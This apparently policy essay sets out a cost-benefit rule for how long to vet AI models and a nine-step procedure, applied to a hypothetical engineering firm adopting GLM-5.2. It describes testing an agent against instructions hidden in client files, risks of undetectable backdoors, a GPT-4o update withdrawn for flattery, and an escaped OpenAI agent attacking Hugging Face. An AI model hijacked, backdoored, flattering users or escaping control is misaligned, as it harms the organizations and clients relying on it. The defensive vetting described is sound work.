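Slow approval delays the use of products that turn out to be safe. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, commonly took a year or more to approve a service. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs it, reported cutting the wait for the final review from more than a year to about five weeks.

A year is far too long to spend vetting an AI model. Z.ai released GLM-5 on February 11, 2026, so a one-year review of it would still have been running in December, after GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 had come out. The agency would then have to choose between approving an old model and starting again with a newer one. In the meantime, some of its staff would probably have started using another chatbot on their phones.

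NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration evaluate AI at the point of purchase for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several models. Agencies could then get results when they need them, instead of waiting for a department to publish them. A private hospital would benefit only if the government released the results.

### When to stop reviewing

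An organization should continue its review for another week if

b < Δp × L,

where b is the benefit it gives up by waiting that week, Δp is how much the week's work reduces the probability of serious harm, and L is the loss if the harm occurs.

Suppose a company would save $5,000 a week with a new model, and a serious failure would cost it $2 million. Delaying adoption for another week of testing breaks even if it cuts the probability of failure by 0.25 percentage points. The company should therefore do a week of testing that cuts the probability by one point, which is worth $20,000, but stop testing and decide if another week would cut it by only 0.1 points, which is worth $2,000.

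Testing usually finds the most problems in the first week. Suppose the company starts with a 3% risk that testing could remove, and each week of testing halves the remaining risk.

| Week of review | Fall in risk | Value of the week | Benefit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 0.75 points | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | 0.375 points | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| 4 | 0.19 points | $3,750 | $5,000 |

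The company should stop after three weeks. It should stop after one if it could save $20,000 a week, and after five if it could save only $1,000.

The same arithmetic applies to waiting for a government's results. Waiting 31 days, as for GLM-5.2, would cost this company about $22,000, so the assessment would have to reduce its risk by 1.1 points to justify the wait. Waiting 253 days, as for R1, would cost about $181,000 and require a reduction of nine points, three times the company's entire risk in the example. A company in this position would do better to run its own tests and read the government's assessment when it appears.

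Removal costs change the calculation because they grow with use. Let R be the cost of removing the model later and Δq the amount by which another week reduces the chance of having to do so. The company should then continue while

b < Δp × L + Δq × R.

Suppose that during the week worth only $2,000, the company would also learn whether the government was about to ban the model, reducing the chance of a forced removal by two percentage points. If the company plans to put the model in 20 products at once, and removal costs $10,000 per product, R is $200,000 and the week is worth another $4,000. The total of $6,000 justifies waiting. With a single product, the total would be only $2,200, and the company should go ahead.

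A company can therefore start using a model before it has finished the review, if it starts small. It gets some of the benefit immediately and can still remove the model easily while it learns more. The rural carriers instead added more Huawei and ZTE equipment every year while the federal government was deciding what to do about it.

The rule doesn't help with a backdoor that the company's tests can't find. Another week of the same tests doesn't reduce that risk, so Δp is close to zero however worried the company is. The worry may be a good reason to exclude the model or limit what it can access, but not to keep testing.

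The formula also leaves out harm to people other than the buyer. If a hospital counts only its own legal costs in L, it will stop reviewing too early, because its patients bear much of the harm and get little of the saving. A small clinic that would close after a $2 million loss should be more cautious than the average alone would justify. When thousands of organizations use the same model, a single flaw could affect all of them in the same week, and none of them would include that risk in its own estimate.

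What an organization loses by waiting is uncertain too, and it isn't always financial. The new model may resist hijacking better than the one in use, in which case every week of review leaves the organization exposed to attacks the new model would have stopped.

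## A vetting procedure applied to one release

Once a company knows how long it can spend on a review, it has to decide what to do in that time. Several governments have published advice on this, and much of it overlaps.

Under Britain's voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity, from January 2025, an organization that adopts a poorly documented model should justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and repeat evaluations itself. In May 2025, CISA and other American security agencies, along with agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, advised organizations to track where their AI data comes from and use digital signatures to detect changes to it. In October, Australia's cyber agency published advice on AI supply chains, which covers poisoned models and malware hidden in model files.

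The German and French cyber agencies assume that nobody should trust a language model. Their August 2025 design principles call for minimal permissions, isolation, checks on inputs and outputs, and human approval of critical actions. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed that financial firms list the AI they use, rate how much harm each use could do, and match their controls to the rating. NIST's voluntary 2023 AI framework also recommends contingency plans for failures in a supplier's AI.

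None of this advice sets a pass mark for a test or a time limit for a review. It also addresses AI in general, so a company still has to find out whether the law restricts a particular developer. Cooley's checklist is more useful on that point. The firm advises clients to check the licence and any trade restrictions on the developer, and to plan for changes in the licence, the law or the model's availability. Cooley also cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing advanced models don't apply to open-weight ones, so a buyer can't assume that officials have reviewed such a model.

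### Nine steps

The table combines this advice with the findings on testing, identity, data and government powers.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence required | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check legal bars | The company's lawyer | Licence, government restriction lists, the company's own contracts | A prohibition, or an unclear contract and no written answer from the customer |
| 2. Identify the model and copy | Head of IT security | Developer's legal name, download source, file hashes, base model | A hash that doesn't match, or an origin nobody can explain |
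| 3. Classify the use | Manager responsible for the work | A list of what the model may read and do | Nobody can complete the list |
| 4. Choose the route of entry | Head of IT security and the lawyer | Where the model runs, who can read the logs, how long the host keeps them | Data would reach someone the law or a contract forbids |
| 5. Contain | System administrator | A demonstration that forbidden connections and commands fail | One of them succeeds |
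| 6. Test on the organization's own tasks | The team that will use the model | Results beside those of the present model | Any serious failure, or results below a minimum set beforehand |
| 7. Admit in stages | Manager responsible for the work | A record of the previous stage | An incident that nobody can explain |
| 8. Monitor | Head of IT security | Logs, security notices, changes in the law | A new legal bar or a newly discovered flaw |
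| 9. Keep a replacement ready | Manager responsible for the work | A rehearsed switch | The replacement fails the rehearsal |

A company can do most of the first two steps once for each model, but it has to repeat the rest for each use. The manager who wants the savings shouldn't be able to overrule the lawyer or the head of IT security. But somebody has to be able to approve the use, and the manager who will be responsible for the work is the natural choice.

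### The firm and the model

Suppose an American engineering firm with 500 employees designs bridges and water plants, mostly for private clients and cities. It has one federal contract, to design a flood wall for the US Army Corps of Engineers, which makes it a defense contractor. It wants to use GLM-5.2 to draft public text, write internal code, and run an agent that answers questions using client files.

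Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026, which counts as day 0 here, though Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, dates the release to June 13. The model has 744 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. In the compressed version that CAISI tested, each parameter takes up one byte, so the weights need about 744 gigabytes of memory and fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which has 1,128 gigabytes.

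The firm's current American model costs $200 a week for drafting and $4,000 for code, and would cost another $2,000 for the agent. Developers can get similar abilities from GLM-5.2 for as little as a quarter of the price, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, which cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, but that comparison uses the price of Z.ai's own API. If the firm instead rents a suitable server at $25 an hour for 60 hours a week, it pays $1,500 regardless of how much it uses the model. The server would save $2,500 a week if used for code alone, $4,500 for code and the agent, and only $500 for the agent alone. Running it day and night just for the agent would cost more than using the American model.

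### Which American restrictions apply to Z.ai

The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 under its former name, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, along with nine related companies. The department said they advance China's military modernization through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Anyone who sends them an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse.

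This rule controls what Americans send to Z.ai. It doesn't mention using weights that Z.ai has already published, so it gives the firm no reason to avoid downloading them. But the export rules cover technical information as well as goods. An engineer who pasted an unpublished pump design into Z.ai's chatbot could be exporting it without a licence. The firm should therefore avoid Z.ai's app and API for technical work, even if it is satisfied with the privacy terms. It should also keep client designs out of any bug report it sends Z.ai.

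Section 1532 of the 2025 defense legislation automatically bans contractors from using AI only if it comes from DeepSeek, High Flyer or a company linked to High Flyer. Summaries differ on how far the legislation reaches beyond DeepSeek, but the section's text, which AGORA reproduces, is clear. A broader category covers AI companies that are based in China or appear on certain US lists. Z.ai qualifies on both grounds, but contractors have to stop using its models only if the Secretary of Defense issues guidance against them, and none appears to have been published. Even then, the ban would apply only to work on defense contracts.

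The flood wall is such a contract. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) says contractors and their subcontractors should expect to certify that they comply. A false certificate could lead to an expensive case under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that deceive the government to get paid. The lawyer should ask the Army's contracting officer in writing whether any guidance covers Z.ai, and keep GLM-5.2 away from the flood wall until the officer answers.

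The firm also has to check the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which was updated on June 10, six days before GLM-5.2 came out. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) includes Alibaba and Baidu. It has no entry under "Beijing Zhipu", but the lawyer should also search for "Zhipu", "Z.ai" and "Knowledge Atlas", an alias that appears on the Entity List. From June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. Because these bans cover what the Pentagon buys, they would matter most to the firm if it delivered software containing a listed company's model.

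The last step is to check for exclusion and removal orders. No order against Z.ai is publicly known. Bot Mutiny describes Mullin's order against DeepSeek, which came 38 days after GLM-5.2's release. Searching SAM.gov isn't enough, because some orders appear only in a particular contract's documents. If the firm finds it has used a prohibited product on the flood wall, it must promptly notify the contracting officer, according to Mondaq.

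A contract with the General Services Administration (GSA) would raise different questions. The March draft of its AI clause, which would have barred foreign AI, defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). It is unclear whether an American product built on Chinese weights would qualify. The agency published its softer version on June 17, day 1 of the firm's review. If that version becomes final, it will impose substantial obligations on contractors that process government data through language models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell & Moring note that a contractor would at least get written notice and a chance to fix a violation before the agency ended the contract for cause.

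The lawyer should repeat the search before each decision because restrictions can change during a review. On day 1, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding those companies to the Entity List but the administration was holding off.

### Day 1: download and wait

On June 17, the firm blocks Z.ai's app and API on its network and keeps GLM-5.2 out of all work on the flood wall. An engineer downloads the weights from Z.ai's page on Hugging Face, records their hashes and stores a copy. No employee uses the model for work yet.

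Meanwhile, the responsible managers list what each use involves. Drafting covers job advertisements and descriptions of finished projects, which the firm publishes anyway. Internal code turns out to be two uses. One is writing ordinary office software, such as a program that books meeting rooms. The other is rewriting old Fortran programs, which calculate loads on pumps and pipes, in Python. A mistake in the rewritten programs could end up in a finished water plant.

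The agent would need access to drawings, contracts and correspondence from about 200 clients. Some clients' contracts forbid sharing their documents with outsiders, so the lawyer decides that the agent must run on a server the firm controls. The firm rents one from an American cloud provider.

Z.ai has published no results on agent hijacking or safeguards, so the firm will have to produce its own evidence on the agent's main risk.

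### Day 7: approve public text

By June 23, two people in marketing have spent an afternoon redrafting 20 old texts with GLM-5.2. They have found several clumsy sentences and one invented award in its drafts. The manager approves using the model for drafting, through an American host, provided an employee checks every fact before publication.

That is a light test, but the waiting rule supports it. Drafting saves at most $150 a week. If an embarrassing mistake would cost $20,000, another week of review would have to cut its probability by 0.75 percentage points just to cover the lost saving. The testers' wages for that week would be more than $150. For the same reason, the firm wouldn't have vetted the model this way for drafting alone.

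The programmers run a larger test on the rented server, with its outgoing connections blocked. They have GLM-5.2 write 410 programs from neutral instructions and another 410 from instructions that mention the firm's name, location and line of work. They then scan all the programs for security flaws, and do the same with the American model. The test can run overnight and would probably detect a difference as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

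They also use the developer's recommended settings. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI engineers left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

If the scans show no meaningful difference, five programmers start using GLM-5.2 on copies of the firm's code, but nothing the model writes goes into use. The firm also tests the agent on invented client files.

### Day 22: approve ordinary code

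The firm has to decide on July 8 without the CAISI report, which doesn't come out until day 31.

On day 13, eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that tests by two private companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, suggested the model was competitive at finding certain security flaws and investigating incidents. These results are a reason to try it as a code reviewer, but they aren't much evidence about whether the code it writes is safe.

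The manager gives more weight to the five programmers' experience. Over two weeks they have compared GLM-5.2's work with the American model's on 60 past jobs whose correct results they know. If GLM-5.2 does about as well, the manager approves it for ordinary internal software. A programmer must read each change, and a scanner must check it. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* quotes Sai Molige of the security company Forescout recommending such scans "regardless of which model wrote it", so the firm applies them to the American model's code too. Load calculations stay off limits until a licensed engineer has checked the rewritten programs against the old ones.

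The agent isn't ready. The firm has tried 300 times to hijack it with instructions hidden in the invented files, and every attempt has failed. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. But if 12 malicious documents reached the agent in a year, a 1% rate would still mean an 11% chance of at least one hijacking. The firm estimates that a hijacking, which would expose 200 clients' files, could cost $3 million.

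Restricting the agent's permissions would help more than running more tests, so the head of IT security removes its email and web access, makes its files read-only, and limits it to one project at a time. A hijacked agent could still give an employee a wrong answer, but it could not send a client's drawings to a stranger. The firm now puts the possible loss at $200,000.

### Day 30: admit the agent to one project

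On July 16 the manager lets the agent work on one real project, for a client that has agreed in writing. The agent must cite the page that supports each answer, and an employee must open that page before relying on the answer. The agent's logs stay on the firm's server, and staff delete them after 30 days. If the first month goes well, the manager can add five more clients.

Moonshot announces Kimi K3 the same day. The firm doesn't restart its vetting with K3 because nobody can download the weights yet, and the 1.56 terabytes of files wouldn't fit in the memory of its rented server anyway.

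| Day | Public text | Internal code | Agent with client files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| 7 | Approved through an American host, with an employee checking facts | Five programmers try it on copies | Tests with invented files |
| 22 | Continues | Approved for ordinary software, with scans and human review | Loses email, web access and permission to change files |
| 30 | Continues | Continues, without load calculations | One consenting client's project |

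The flood wall remains off limits in every row.

CAISI's report comes out the next day. Its hijacking results are consistent with the firm's own, so they give no reason to withdraw the agent, but they also give little reason to expand its access, because CAISI used different tools and documents. In the report, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Claude Opus 4.8 on PortBench, which tests the kind of rewriting the firm wants to do on its Fortran programs, so the manager gives that job to the American model.

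### After day 30

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Nobody will fix the firm's copy of GLM-5.2 in that way, so the firm needs a named employee who checks Z.ai's page, CAISI's publications and the restriction lists every week.

The obvious replacement is the American model the firm already pays for. The programmers rerun their 60 jobs on it every three months so they know the switch will work. Alibaba's Qwen would be a poor second choice for this firm because Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list.

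The American supply can fail as well. A firm that depended on Anthropic's Fable 5 would have been without it from four days before GLM-5.2's weights came out until day 14. A tested copy of GLM-5.2 would have been useful then, even to a firm that preferred Fable. ITPro describes another such case, in which Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help deal with an attack by an escaped OpenAI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded that organizations should have a tested open-weight model in reserve, because a closed model's safeguards can prevent defenders from using it to investigate an attack.

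Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on day 59. The firm shouldn't carry over its old approval, but it can reuse its old tests, so vetting the new version should take days rather than weeks. Later versions may be harder to get. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China's October draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. If Z.ai could offer a future model to foreigners only through its own service, the firm couldn't use it for technical work because of the Entity List.

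### The same procedure for an unknown American start-up

Now suppose the model comes from a start-up in the firm's own city. It is about as good as GLM-5.2 and costs the same, but it is available only through the start-up's API. The company is a year old and has never released a model.

The legal check is shorter, but the lawyer still has to do it. Section 1532 would apply automatically if High Flyer had funded the start-up, and might apply if the start-up had built its model from DeepSeek's weights. An American developer can also get into trouble with the Pentagon without such ties. When Hegseth moved against Anthropic, he asserted that defense contractors could not do any business with the company, according to National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic*.

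Identifying the model is harder than with GLM-5.2. The firm has no access to the weights and can't hash them, so it asks the start-up to name the base model in the contract and compares the API's answers with those of likely candidates. The contract can also require the start-up to give notice before it changes the model, a commitment nobody could get from Z.ai for a free download. If the start-up breaches the contract, the firm can sue it in a local court.

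Containment hardly changes, since attackers can hijack American models too. In the public hijacking competition that CAISI helped analyze, attacks that succeeded against the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. The firm should include those attacks in its tests of the start-up's model. Its own tests matter more this time because no government is likely to publish test results for this model. The firm also has to repeat the tests whenever the start-up updates the model.

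Drafting still passes on day 7 and ordinary code on day 22, provided the start-up promises not to train on the code. The agent doesn't get access to client files on day 30, because every document it opened would go to the start-up, and several clients' contracts forbid that. The firm would first need the clients' consent, evidence of how the start-up protects its logs, and a plan in case the start-up goes out of business. For example, the start-up could leave a copy of the weights with a third party, which would release it to customers if the start-up failed.

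So the Chinese model gets limited access to client files before the local start-up's model does, because the two are deployed differently. If the start-up offered its weights for download, the firm could run its agent in the same container.

### Where each position would object

A supporter of excluding Chinese developers would object most to that last result. The firm's tests can't rule out a backdoor in GLM-5.2, and the agent saves only about $104,000 a year, or 0.1% of a $100 million firm's revenue. If a breach would cost $3 million, excluding the model is worth losing those savings once the annual probability of a breach exceeds about 3.5%. The firm can reply that it has limited the possible loss to $200,000, which raises that threshold to 52%.

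The same critic argues more persuasively that keeping two models for two kinds of work invites mistakes, because a hurried engineer may paste text from the Army's flood-wall contract into the wrong one. The firm can give the flood-wall team separate accounts with no access to GLM-5.2, but a company with a dozen federal contracts might reasonably decide that one approved model is simpler.

The firm had the weights but never ran a backdoor scanner on them, and supporters of testing would object. Scanners miss some backdoors and raise false alarms, but running one would have taken little extra work once the server was in place. The firm should add a scan to step 6 and treat an alarm as a reason to look further. Supporters of testing might also object to the timing, which is easier to defend. The firm admitted the agent one day before CAISI published the best available evidence, but it couldn't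 have known the report was coming, and the agent's first stage was small enough to reverse in an afternoon.

People who want the same rules for every model would approve of most of the procedure but object to keeping GLM-5.2 out of the flood wall work only because of where it came from, since behind a firewall it sends nothing to Beijing. The firm answers that a customer may set conditions on its own contract, and that asking the contracting officer takes only one letter. The same critics would also ask why the American model already has access to email and the web when GLM-5.2 does not. The firm approved the American model two years earlier, before it had a procedure, and has never tried to hijack it. It should now put that model through the same nine steps.
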